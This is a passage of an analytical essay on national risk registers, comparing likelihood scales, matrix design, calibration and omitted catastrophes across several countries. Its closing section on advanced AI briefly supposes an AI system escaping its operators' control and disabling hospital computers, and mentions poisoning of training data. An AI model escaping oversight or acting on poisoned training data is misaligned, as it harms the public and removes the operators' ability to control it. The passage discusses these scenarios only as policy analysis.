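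The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested the labels on the axes. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times greater than the one before. People who saw the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.61 correct comparisons out of 18, and people who saw the 1-to-625 labels averaged 10.39.

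Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which is easier to answer from the multiplying labels, but the advantage remained clear when the researchers excluded those questions. Many readers apparently don't apply the fivefold rule when the labels run from 1 to 5, even if someone has just explained it. The multiplying labels helped a lot, but people using them still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

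These results may not fully apply to emergency planners. Each matrix in the study showed only one or two risks, whereas the national matrix has more than 70 points. The 359 participants in the second experiment who had used matrices before did comparatively well with the standard design. Planners who use the register every year may have learned to read it, but the government also wants businesses and voluntary organisations to use it, and many of their staff will see it only occasionally.

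Sutherland and Protopopescu note in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* that the government's 2020 register used the logarithmic cell shape, which is one of the less effective changes. The current register still scores both axes from 1 to 5. Labels that multiply at each step would suit its likelihood axis well, but they could mislead on the impact axis, where a label of 625 would suggest that a catastrophic event is about five times as bad as a significant one. A disaster that kills 10 million people is at least 10,000 times as deadly as a significant event.

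### Colours and planning decisions

Colours can add a further bias. Two randomised studies reported in *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence that people prefer measures that move a risk into a different colour, even when another measure would do more good. The effect was stronger among, or limited to, people who were good with numbers. The researchers called the evidence preliminary because the effect was not consistent across levels of impact.

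Suppose a risk matrix changes from amber to red at a likelihood of 5%, and two emergencies would each kill 100 people. One measure cuts the likelihood of the first from 5.5% to 4.5%, which prevents one expected death. Another cuts the likelihood of the second from 24% to 6%, which prevents 18 expected deaths. The first measure may look more successful because it is the only one that moves an emergency from red to amber.

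A matrix's shading may also affect how serious a risk seems. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), a study of wildfire maps, found evidence that people interpret darker colours as greater risk. An earlier study had found that people underestimated the danger when a map used transparency to represent it. If the same is true of matrices, putting rare catastrophes in a pale square could make them seem minor.

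Proto and colleagues suggest leaving colours out when the aim is to inform people without bias, but think they may be useful for indicating what action to take. The Cabinet Office's older method used red, amber, yellow and green this way, to help decide which risks needed their own plans. Staffordshire still grades the squares of its matrix in four levels, from "low" to "critical".

When colours determine who has to write a plan, a department could move its risk out of the red zone and avoid a good deal of work by revising the likelihood from 5.1% to 4.9%. Outside experts therefore had most reason to look closely at risks just below a boundary.

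Cox's conditions imply that no single colour is right for every risk in the top left corner of the UK matrix, which holds severe but less likely risks. The Cabinet Office's method fits this, because it allowed case-by-case decisions about those risks.

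## How other countries draw the scale

Governments draw likelihood scales differently, and the choice of scale matters most for rare events. A disaster that strikes once in 10,000 years on average gets the lowest of five likelihood scores in the UK, but would be in the third-lowest of eight classes in Switzerland.

Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway all publish the boundaries of their likelihood bands. The Swiss boundaries are in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), which covers the country's 2025 assessment. RIVM (2022), the Dutch public health institute, published the method for the 2022 government-wide risk analysis. Norway's scale comes from the Directorate for Civil Protection's *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019).

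| Country | What analysts estimate | Window | Bands | Lowest band | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Return period | None | 8 | Less than once in 30,000 years | Separate plausibility index |
| Netherlands | Probability | 5 years | 5, with subclasses | Under 0.05% | Same five letters, defined in words |
| UK | Probability | 5 years (2 for attacks) | 5 | Under 0.2% | Same percentage bands |
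| Norway | Probability | 100 years | 5 | Under 10% | No likelihood given |

A return period is the average time between events. An event with a return period of 50 years has a 2% chance of happening in any one year and about an 18% chance over ten years. The Swiss text gives 20% because it multiplies 2% by ten, which is slightly wrong for frequent events but almost exact for rare ones.

Converted to annual chances, the boundaries for accidents and natural hazards are:

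| Boundary, starting from the rarest | Switzerland | Netherlands | UK | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0033% (1 in 30,000) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.11% (1 in 950) |
| Second | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.51% (1 in 200) |
| Third | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) | 1.0% (1 in 100) | 1.0% (1 in 100) | 1.2% (1 in 84) |
| Fourth | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 12.9% (1 in 8) | 5.6% (1 in 18) | 2.3% (1 in 44) |
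| Fifth | 0.33% (1 in 300) | – | – | – |
| Sixth | 1% (1 in 100) | – | – | – |
| Seventh | 3.3% (1 in 30) | – | – | – |

The Dutch boundaries are the same as those in the UK registers of 2012 and 2013. The UK later moved to fivefold steps, while the Netherlands kept tenfold ones. Both scales still have a boundary at 5% over five years, but two steps below that, the Dutch boundary is 0.05% and the British one is 0.2%. RIVM defends the wide steps by arguing that most estimates combine incomplete data with expert opinion, so a finer scale would suggest more accuracy than analysts have.

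Norway's window is twenty times as long as the UK's, but its lowest band includes more events because that band extends up to a 10% chance. The Norwegian directorate adopted the 100-year window in 2019 to get larger numbers that people would find easier to understand. It then spaced the bands fairly evenly between 0% and 100%, which put all four boundaries between once in 950 years and once in 44 years and left little detail at either end. A longer window helps distinguish rare events only if the lowest boundary is also low enough, and Norway's scale puts everything rarer than once in 950 years in one band. At the other end, an event that happens every 20 years on average has a 99% chance over a century, so it is in the same band as one that happens every year.

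Canada is missing from the table because Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes expert likelihood ratings without giving numerical boundaries. The department's analysts do use average annual loss, the expected financial loss per year, when deciding how large each scenario should be.

### Two rare disasters on each scale

Suppose two disasters would each kill 100,000 people, and one happens every 3,000 years on average and the other every 10,000 years. The first has an expected loss of 33 deaths a year and the second 10. The four scales treat them as follows:

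| Country | Once in 3,000 years | Once in 10,000 years | Different band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Class L4 | Class L3 | Yes |
| Netherlands | 0.17% over five years, class B | 0.05% over five years, class A | Yes |
| UK | 0.17% over five years, score 1 | 0.05% over five years, score 1 | No |
| Norway | 3.3% over 100 years, "very low" | 1.0% over 100 years, "very low" | No |

The Swiss and Dutch results are partly due to luck, because the rarer disaster lies almost exactly on a class boundary in both countries. If it had a return period of 9,000 years instead, its five-year chance would be 0.056%, and the Dutch would put both disasters in class B. Swiss analysts would also put disasters with return periods of 3,500 and 9,000 years in the same class.

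Both countries have a second way to preserve the difference. When Dutch analysts can estimate a probability, they may divide each of the four lower classes into low, middle and high. The rarer disaster, with a return period of 9,000 years, would be "B-low" and the other "B-middle". The analysts also record a lower and an upper limit for each estimate, to reflect weak evidence or disagreement among experts. Swiss analysts plot a hazard at its estimated frequency when they have a specific figure, and use the middle of the class only when they don't. Their frequency axis is logarithmic, so the two disasters would be at visibly different heights whatever class they were in.

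Norwegian officials print the percentage as well as the band, so a reader could tell a 1% disaster from a 3% one even though both would be in the same band.

None of the four sets of bands separates a disaster that happens every 100,000 years from one that happens every million years. Even the lowest Dutch subclass begins at about once in 50,000 years. Readers need the likelihood estimate itself to tell such rare events apart.

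### Which events count

A scale with room for very rare disasters is of little use if officials don't rate such disasters on it. Switzerland outlines three scenarios for each hazard (significant, major and extreme) but rates only the major one on its matrix. The matrix therefore includes an earthquake of about magnitude 6.5 that causes damage up to 80 kilometres away, but omits one of about magnitude 7.0 that strikes on a winter night and causes damage up to 120 kilometres away.

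The Federal Office for Civil Protection gives two reasons. Using the same intensity for every hazard makes the results comparable, and the very high damage from extreme events could strongly influence priorities without helping anyone write a contingency plan. The second reason would be sound if the matrix only guided emergency planners, but the office also uses it to set priorities for reducing risk, and the size of the rarest events matters for that.

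The Dutch and Norwegian methods are clearer than the UK's about which event a percentage describes. RIVM tells analysts to estimate the chance of a whole group of scenarios with similarly serious consequences, because any exact chain of events is practically unique. Analysts start by arranging the events that could lead to the disaster in a tree. For example, if there were a 2% chance of an extreme storm surge in five years and a 4% chance that a major dike would then fail, the combined chance would be 0.08%, which is class B.

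Norwegian analysts publish both the chance of a specific scenario and the "transferred likelihood", which is the chance of something similar anywhere in the country. They estimated a 4% chance over 100 years of a serious quick clay landslide in one district of Trondheim, which counts as "very low". The chance of one in any of the ten densely populated areas in Norway where such a landslide could happen was 35%, which counts as "low". The directorate warns that a landslide elsewhere might do more or less damage, so readers can't simply combine the national likelihood with the harm described for Trondheim.

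Switzerland also checks likelihoods across hazards, a step the UK's published method doesn't describe. For the 2025 assessment, experts from government, business and universities met in three workshops to compare the ratings of every hazard and correct distortions. They could move a rating by at most one step, which prevents poorly supported changes but could also preserve a large mistake.

### Deliberate attacks

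The UK gives attacks and accidents the same percentage bands. The other three countries are less confident that they can estimate the probability of an attack.

Norway gives no likelihood for intentional acts, mainly because their likelihood can change faster than that of accidents. The UK gives the same reason for its two-year window. The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection's *Analyses of Crisis Scenarios 2019* still includes attacks with natural events and major accidents, so planners can compare their consequences. The directorate no longer sorts its scenarios into those three groups, because the same emergency can have different causes. For instance, lightning or an arsonist could start the same forest fire.

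The Dutch method uses verbal descriptions to grade the likelihood of attacks from A to E. Class A means there are no concrete signs of an attack and analysts can't really imagine one, while class E means there are concrete signs that it could happen. Analysts raise the grade by one if the target is poorly protected and lower it by one if it is well protected. An attack that is conceivable but shows no concrete signs starts at C, and becomes D if the target is vulnerable. A class D accident has a 5–50% chance over five years, but the guidance gives no percentage for a class D attack, so the two grades aren't directly comparable.

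Switzerland avoids this confusion by putting attacks on a separate matrix. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025* explains that the likelihood of malicious acts is hard to determine, so experts rate their plausibility instead. They give one score from 1 to 5 for the attackers' intent and ability, based on intelligence and past events, and another for the attack's feasibility. The plausibility index is the average of the two scores.

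Averaging the scores for intent and feasibility can give very different attacks the same rating. An easy attack that nobody seems to be planning might score 1 for intent and 5 for feasibility, which gives an index of 3, or "quite plausible". A very difficult attack that a group clearly wants to carry out could score 5 for intent and 1 for feasibility and get the same index. If analysts multiplied probabilities instead, an attack that nobody wanted to carry out would have a chance close to zero, however easy it was. Experts review the index afterwards, so they may catch some of these cases.

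The Swiss office states that readers can't compare plausibility with frequency, even though both of its matrices show damage in Swiss francs. A Swiss official can see that an attack would do more damage than a flood, but not whether it is the bigger risk. UK officials merged their two charts in 2019 to make that comparison possible. The British approach is more useful if the attack percentages are roughly right, but the Swiss approach is safer if they are often wrong by a factor of ten.

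### Frequency ranges in the United States

The US government first produced its Strategic National Risk Assessment in 2011 to support a new national preparedness goal. In the second edition, *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* (2015), analysts estimated how many times a year each event would happen, with low, best and high figures. The assessment did not use bands or a plausibility index.

The American analysts estimated frequencies because some of their events could happen more than once a year, which the UK's top likelihood band doesn't show. Each frequency covered every event above a stated threshold, which for floods was $100 million in direct economic losses. The analysts' best estimate was four such floods a year, with a range from one every two years to ten a year.

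The threshold also makes it clear that the number covers every event at least that bad. But the number is a poor guide to the worst events, because a $100 million flood and a $100 billion flood each count once, though only the second would overwhelm the country's emergency services. The thresholds also varied by type of event. Droughts and winter storms had to cause $1 billion in losses, because smaller ones happen several times a year, while a dam failure counted if it killed one person.

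The analysts gave ranges to avoid "false precision". They intended the results for rough comparisons, within a factor of about ten, and reported only differences that remained significant despite the uncertainty. If they had assessed the two disasters from the earlier example with a tenfold range for each, they would have put the more frequent one at between once in 950 and once in 9,500 years, and the rarer one at between once in 3,200 and once in 32,000 years. These ranges overlap, so the analysts would probably not have ranked one disaster above the other. A UK reader can't rank them either, but only the American reader would know that weak evidence was the reason.

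For most events, the analysts used historical records. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, they mainly asked experts, and those estimates went into the classified version, so the public couldn't see the frequencies that were hardest to check. The government also treated different kinds of harm separately and refused to put a dollar value on deaths. Switzerland, by contrast, converts twelve kinds of damage into francs, counting each death as 7.4 million, and adds them up.

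The US government released a public version of the 2011 assessment but marked the 2015 findings "For Official Use Only". A copy now online carries a 2021 note that the restriction does not apply. After 2015, national risk assessment in the United States seems to have split into several narrower projects, only some of them public.

One was a separate series for the Department of Homeland Security's own strategic planning. Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018), in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, set out the method that the research organisation RAND designed for it. For each threat, analysts reported the average number of deaths per year and the largest number in a single episode, and rated how precise the estimates were. Together, the two death figures would distinguish a threat that kills people steadily from a rare catastrophe with the same expected loss, which a single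 score can't do. RAND published the method, but its summaries of the individual threats went into a restricted volume.

The public now has the National Risk Index, an online tool from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that scores communities' risk from natural hazards. It is much narrower than the 2015 assessment because it doesn't cover terrorism or industrial accidents. Its future is also uncertain. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, recommended that FEMA test how much the scores depend on its choice of data and methods. FEMA's parent department refused, saying it planned no ongoing updates to the data, but its reply to another recommendation referred to regular updates of the same dataset.

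### The catastrophes that assessments omit

The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticise governments for leaving almost all of the very largest risks out of national assessments and for not explaining the assumptions behind their rankings. Their paper, *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2023.

To test the assumptions, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied the choice of scenario, the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate on future harm (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. According to their summary, the order changed in seven of eight analyses.

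The choice of scenario can change how two risks rank. Suppose a challenging version of one risk has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and its worst case has a 0.01% chance of killing a million. The expected losses are 10 and 100 deaths. For a second risk, the challenging version has a 5% chance of killing 500 people and the worst case has a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000, which gives 25 and 5 deaths. The second risk ranks higher than the first if officials assess challenging scenarios, but lower if they assess worst cases.

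Boyd and Wilson also looked at five real national assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not consider the global consequences. They call such omissions a critical error of process. They argue that several existential risks have a higher expected death toll than everything else governments usually assess, even over a single year and counting only people alive today.

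That claim depends heavily on the probabilities. A disaster that killed all 67 million people in the UK would have the same expected loss as the register's pandemic if its annual chance were between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 1,600. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether any existential risk is that likely.

The researchers accept that these probabilities are very uncertain, but point out that so are the probabilities of risks that governments already rate. Switzerland put the chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 a year in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 a year in 2020. On today's Swiss scale, that revision would move the storm down three classes. This supports the researchers' case for including uncertain risks.

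Some omissions aren't caused by the scale. Boyd and Wilson put the annual chance of an eruption like Tambora's, somewhere in the world, at about 1 in 625. That is above the lowest band in all four countries, even Norway, but neither the Swiss nor the UK assessment mentioned such an eruption.

Countries also disagree about the dangers they do include. CSS's *National risk assessments of cross-border risks*, a 2023 report by Kevin Kohler, compared how nine European countries and the insurer Swiss Re rated pandemics, nuclear accidents, severe space weather, volcanic eruptions and electricity shortages. The ratings differed notably in both likelihood and impact, even though the countries face related risks. Some of the differences may arise because countries chose different scenarios. Switzerland estimated the chance of a volcano affecting it at 1 in 70,000, while the UK's range was 1 in 20 to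 1 in 4, so the two governments were almost certainly rating different events.

Kohler also found that Covid-19 had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the assessments. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories roughly large enough for it, and even those would put a much worse pandemic in the same category as Covid-19. Boyd and Wilson found the same limit when they used the Swiss method in a workshop on nuclear war. The top Swiss category for deaths starts at 10,000, compared with 1,000 in the UK and 300 in Norway.

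One proposal is to replace the risk matrix with a ranking by expected harm, once the public and experts had agreed on the scenarios, the time horizon and the discount rate. A ranking would make the largest risks much harder to overlook. It would also need to show a range for each risk, because a strict order could look more certain than any of the estimates behind it.

EU member states must produce risk assessments every three years, and following the European Commission's advice would lead them to include more rare catastrophes. Boyd and Wilson, citing Kohler's study, report that the Commission recommends including any risk whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, however improbable, and ideally looking 25 to 35 years ahead. The UK's old minimum likelihood for inclusion, by contrast, generally applied to accidents and natural hazards whatever their impact.

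The United States has gone furthest towards what Boyd and Wilson want. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, required the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks separately from ordinary emergencies. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. It covered the risks over the next 30 years from asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and artificial intelligence.

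## Whether the ratings can be checked against events

One scenario's outcome can't show whether its likelihood rating was right. If officials give a scenario a 5–25% chance, the rating could be accurate whether or not the scenario happens. But a large set of ratings can be tested by checking whether the share of scenarios that happened in each band roughly matches the band's percentage range. Forecasters call ratings that pass this test "calibrated".

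Running the test on the register would require the percentage officials estimated for each scenario, the dates its window opened and closed, a rule for deciding whether it had happened, and a final verdict, preferably from outside the department that made the estimate. The government publishes the bands and the length of the windows but not the rest. It is also too early to test most of the ratings. The first public register with the current bands came out in August 2023, so its five-year windows run until 2028, and the government has already replaced that edition twice.

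### How many events the 2025 ratings imply

The UK government plotted 70 points on its 2025 matrix. Readers can still work out how many scenarios should happen within their windows if the ratings are right, by multiplying the number of points in each band by the band's limits.

| Likelihood score | Chance over the window | Points | Scenarios expected to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | 8 | 2 to 8 |
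| 4 | 5–25% | 16 | 0.8 to 4 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 21 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 10 | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 15 | 0 to 0.03 |

These figures are rough, because the windows differ and some points are averages for groups of attacks.

The 5–25% band is the easiest to test. If all 16 of its risks had a 25% chance and were independent, the chance of eight or more happening would be less than 3%, so eight would be strong evidence that officials had rated these risks too low. It would be harder to show that they had rated them too high, because if each risk had only a 5% chance, there would be a 44% chance that none happened. In the top band, even if every risk happened, that would not show that the ratings were too low, because the band extends to near certainty.

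Risks are not really independent, which weakens the test. A single storm can flood a city and cut off its electricity and telephones, so several scenarios could happen together even if officials had estimated each one correctly.

The lowest band is almost impossible to confirm this way. All 15 of its entries are accidents, natural hazards or animal diseases, so their likelihood is assessed over five years. Even if each had a 0.2% chance of happening in that time, which is the band's upper limit, one of them would happen only about every 167 years on average. Any given five-year window would have a 97% chance of passing without one.

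Five years without an event would also be likely if the ratings were badly wrong. If the true chance of each event were 2%, ten times the limit, the chance that none happened would still be 74%. Ruling out an average chance of 2% with 95% confidence would take 50 years without an event, and ruling out an average above 0.2% would take about 500 years.

An event in this band would be much stronger evidence about the ratings than five years without one. The chance of at least one event in five years is 3% if every risk is at the band's limit, and 26% if every risk is ten times as likely as that. A single event would therefore be a good reason to recheck the other 14 ratings.

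Older records can help, but often not by much. Britain has had no catastrophic dam failure since 1925, and the 2025 register put the chance of a reservoir or dam collapse at 0.2–1%. If the chance over five years were 1%, Britain would have an 82% chance of going a century without a failure. At 5%, it would still have a 36% chance, so a hundred years of evidence can't clearly separate a score of 2 from a score of 3. Near misses provide more data, such as the spillway damage at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire that forced people to leave their homes in 2019. Engineers can study how often such damage occurs and how close it comes to causing a collapse.

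### Worst cases and milder events

It can be difficult to decide whether a scenario has happened. The 2025 register has an entry for the simultaneous loss of all fixed and mobile communications in one region, with most landline and internet connections down for several days. Officials rated it at 1–5% over five years, or about once in 100 to 500 years. Yet the entry describes Storm Arwen in November 2021 and Storm Eunice a few months later as "recent examples of a similar scale event". Millions of customers lost mobile and fixed-line access during Arwen.

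The published description isn't precise enough to establish whether those storms count as the scenario. If they do, the rating looks much too low, but it could still be right if they don't count because some connections in each region kept working. The neighbouring entry, for a regional failure of the electricity network, avoids this problem by describing the power cuts in the same two storms as "smaller-scale".

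The government does look back at recent emergencies, but it doesn't compare them with their ratings. In its 2026 implementation report, the Cabinet Office lists eight examples of incidents from the previous year that needed a cross-government response:

- drought and heatwaves in summer 2025
- the Manchester synagogue attack in October 2025
- storms Chandra, Goretti and Ingrid in January 2026
- the conflict in the Middle East
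- a meningitis B outbreak in Kent
- the Golders Green terrorist attack
- a hantavirus outbreak on the ship MV Hondius in May 2026
- record temperatures in June 2026, which reached 37.3°C in Suffolk.

Several of these events belong to the same category as an entry in the register but seem much milder than its worst case. The UK government uses hantavirus as an example of its "emerging infectious disease" entry, which has an impact score of 4 (201 to 1,000 deaths). The response to the hantavirus outbreak on the ship included evacuating just over 20 British nationals. Anyone who counted that outbreak as an occurrence of the register's scenario would conclude that officials had underestimated the risk, but the officials may have been estimating the chance of something far worse.

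The Middle East conflict may be a better test. In January 2025 the government raised the likelihood of "disruption to global oil trade routes" from 0.2–1% to 1–5%. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office had warned that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, would keep energy costs high. The closure looks close to a worst case for oil shipping.

The closure does not show that the rating was wrong. The 1–5% band contains 21 points, so the ratings predict up to about one such event per window on average. The order of the entries suggests that officials left the risk at 1–5% on the 2026 matrix. They may have been rating the chance of a further closure, or they may not have finished reassessing the risk.

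### Emergencies that had no entry

Comparing ratings with outcomes would miss any emergency that officials had not rated. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull grounded flights across Europe. According to Research Professional News' *Concerns over lack of transparency in UK science advice during emergencies*, a committee of MPs found that the government had removed air-travel disruption caused by natural disasters from its risk assessment in 2009, although earth scientists objected. The ash cloud cost the UK economy hundreds of millions of pounds, and the MPs thought the damage could have been less severe.

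Sir John Beddington, then the government's chief scientific adviser, accepted the criticism. In *Emergency plans 'need scientists'*, he pointed to how often Icelandic volcanoes erupt and said, "We should have had that on the risk register." The MPs were most concerned that the Cabinet Office had not consulted him enough when it drew up the assessment, and they recommended giving the chief scientist a formal role.

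Officials then added two kinds of eruption to the public register, according to the UK government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2011). One was an explosive eruption that produces a lot of ash, like the one in 2010. The other was a gas-rich eruption like that of Laki in 1783–84, which spread a poisonous smog over Europe and caused crop failures, famine and thousands of deaths. The Associated Press's *Solar storms join floods, terrorism as risks to UK* (2012) reported that the government considered a gas-rich eruption one of the country's highest-priority risks.

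By 2025 officials had reversed that order. The register's main scenario was an ash-rich eruption that severely disrupts flights for up to 15 days and moderately disrupts them for ten more. Officials described a gas-rich eruption as less likely and less harmful, and said it would probably pose limited risk to aircraft. They also mentioned a far larger eruption that would cause devastation across the northern hemisphere, but did not score it separately.

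The government rated the ash scenario at 5–25% over five years, or once in about 18 to 97 years. The 2010 ash cloud was milder than this scenario, since the main closure of UK airspace lasted about six days. One closure of that kind in roughly 70 years of jet travel suggests a chance of about 7% over five years. The worse scenario should be rarer, so it probably belongs near the bottom of the band or just below it, though one event is very little evidence.

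In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, exposing another gap in the register. The 2025 edition mentioned the outage in its foreword but had no entry for a general failure of this kind. The government added one, "digital resilience failure", in 2026.

The new scenario is much worse than the 2024 outage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the scenario includes a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting. The matrix places its likelihood at 5–25%, with an uncertainty range from 1% to over 25%. The 2024 outage shows that one error can spread very widely, but it is weaker evidence of how often such an error would shut down so many services at once.

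The UK already had an entry for a national power failure when Spain and Portugal suffered a blackout in April 2025. The UK scenario is a winter failure of the whole transmission system, with full restoration taking up to seven days, whereas the blackout happened in spring and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. The UK government has used lessons from the blackout in the 2026 edition of its register.

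Foreign events give officials a larger sample for checking a British rating, though they can't confirm it directly. In 2025 the government put the chance of a national grid failure within five years at 1–5%. At that rate, 30 countries with equally reliable grids would together average 0.3 to 1.5 such failures every five years. The Iberian blackout is compatible with that, though grids differ and the UK scenario is more severe. The same method could help check ratings for other rare accidents that happen in many countries, if officials adjust for differences in safety.

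### How far scores move between editions

When officials revise a score without any obvious change in the danger, the size of the revision gives some idea of how uncertain the score was. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, the government listed only three score changes, each by one step. Most risks also kept their likelihood scores in 2026, but some moved much further:

| Risk | Impact score, 2025 to 2026 | Likelihood in 2025 | Likelihood in 2026 |
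|---|---|---|---|
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 1 to 5 | 0.2–1% | 5–25% |
| Accidental disruption of space-based services | 3 to 4 | 0.2–1% | 5–25% |
| Earthquake | 1 to 3 | Under 0.2% | 1–5% |
| Deliberate disruption of space systems | 4 to 4 | 1–5% | 5–25% |
| Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK | 4 to 4 | 5–25% | 1–5% |

The government doesn't name the earthquake entry in its 2026 guide, but the entry can be identified with fair confidence from its place in the numbering. The likelihood rating for larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks also appears to have fallen by two steps.

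The water entry changed the most. In April 2025 Staffordshire Prepared also rated its likelihood at 0.2–1% and gave it the lowest impact score. If both impact scores rested on deaths, the expected loss would have risen more than 600-fold between the two editions, from at most 0.08 deaths (1% × 8) to at least 50 (5% × 1,000). A proper comparison would use disruption to essential services instead of deaths, but the change is still very large.

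The government has explained the higher impact score, but it has not said in its guide why the likelihood rose at least fivefold. The Cabinet Office's online entry, *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, assumed a regional failure, with water companies providing another supply within 24 hours. The 2026 guide discusses outages that affect hundreds of thousands of customers or last for weeks or months, and might require evacuations. If the scenario did change to a more severe one, that alone should have lowered the likelihood, so officials must have changed their view of how often supplies fail, found new causes of failure, or redefined the event in some other way.

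The whole 2026 band for the likelihood of water failure lies above the 2023 uncertainty range, which was 0.2–5% according to The Water Report's *Risk register provides odds calculations* (2023). Even a good range will sometimes miss, but a hospital that had planned for the top of this one would still have underestimated the latest rating. If the true chance did not change between 2025 and 2026, at least one of the two estimates was wrong by a factor of more than two, and the error could easily have been a factor of ten or more.

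The earthquake rating is a useful comparison because the natural rate of earthquakes can hardly have changed in 18 months. In the 2025 scenario, the shaking reaches up to 8 on the European Macroseismic Scale, which measures an earthquake's effects on people and buildings. The 1884 Colchester earthquake reached 8 and left about 1,200 buildings in need of repair. One such earthquake in two centuries suggests a chance of about 2.5% over five years, which fits the 2026 band. If the 2025 rating had been right, the chance of at least one in two centuries would have been less than 8%.

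Part of the change in the two space entries could reflect a real change in the danger, since there are more satellites and hostile states may have become more capable. The government could make this clear by stating whether each revision reflects a change in the danger, the evidence, the scenario or the method. Its 2025 table of changes gave only the old and new scores. Without the reasons, a business can't tell whether water supplies have become less reliable since 2025 or were always this likely to fail.

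## How advanced AI has been placed on national registers

The UK's public risk matrix does not plot advanced AI separately. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a category it does not score, and expects officials to consider it when they score emergencies that AI could make worse, such as cyber attacks. The government keeps scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems in a separate register and does not appear to have published ratings for them.

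### Acute and chronic risks

The register covers only acute risks, which the UK government defines in its 2026 guide as "discrete, time bound events" that require a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks do their damage gradually. According to the government's 2023 register, officials usually tackle them by changing policy or strategy.

A chronic risk can already be causing harm. The 2023 edition estimates that antimicrobial resistance, which the government counts as chronic, causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. At that rate it would cause 38,000 deaths over five years, slightly below 42,000, the lower figure for expected deaths from the register's pandemic scenario.

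Earlier editions of the register included some chronic risks, such as serious and organised crime. Officials left them out of the classified 2022 assessment and the 2023 public register. The stated aim was to make both easier for emergency planners to use. This seems reasonable, because the register rates the chance of a risk occurring at least once in five years, which doesn't suit continuous harm. Organised crime costs the UK at least £37 billion every year, so its likelihood would be 100%.

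The government often divides a subject in two. It lists the long-term trend as a chronic risk and the sudden events that the trend can produce as acute risks:

| Subject | Chronic risk | Acute risks on the register |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attacks in public places, hostage taking |
| Cyber security | Changes in the nature of cyber threats | Cyber attacks on infrastructure |
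| Climate | Climate change | Flooding, heatwaves |
| Animal disease | Animal diseases | Outbreaks of foot and mouth disease and avian influenza |
| AI | Impacts from the use and capability of AI | None of its own |

Antimicrobial resistance also has no acute entry, but it is hard to imagine it becoming an emergency on a particular day. An AI system that escaped its operators' control and disabled hospital computers would be a discrete event, even if a long-term trend had led to it.

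### What the Chronic Risks Analysis covers

As early as 2023, the UK government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but both of its examples were chronic: more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy. The January 2025 register also referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis.

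The fullest public assessment is in the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, published in July 2025, which includes AI among its 26 risks. For each risk, officials reviewed the evidence, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore how it might develop, and mapped its links to other risks. They did not score likelihood or impact. The government argues that traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring.

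This argument works for much of the AI chapter. There is little point in estimating the chance that AI will affect employment, because it almost certainly will, and what matters is how much. But officials could estimate the chance that AI will displace more than a given number of workers by a given year.

The chapter concentrates on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. It covers biased decisions, invasions of privacy, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, job losses and rising energy use, as well as the risk that attackers could insert harmful data into a model's training data. In the short term, officials expected easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, to help less sophisticated criminals and other malicious actors. In the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs AI would displace and whether countries would enter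 an AI arms race, which would make international agreement on misuse harder.

The chapter does not mention loss of control. It comes closest in its opening definition, which includes the possibility of AI advancing faster than safety measures. It cites the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, as one of its examples of action against AI risks, but it doesn't describe what would happen if a model escaped human oversight.

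The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be a long gap for a subject that changes as fast as AI. Officials have updated some of their other work sooner. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) revised scenarios the office first developed in 2023. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the scenarios range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to very rapid progress with strong economic growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". They are meant to help policymakers test their plans against different futures, and the office notes that they are not a statement of policy.

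### AI inside the scores for other risks

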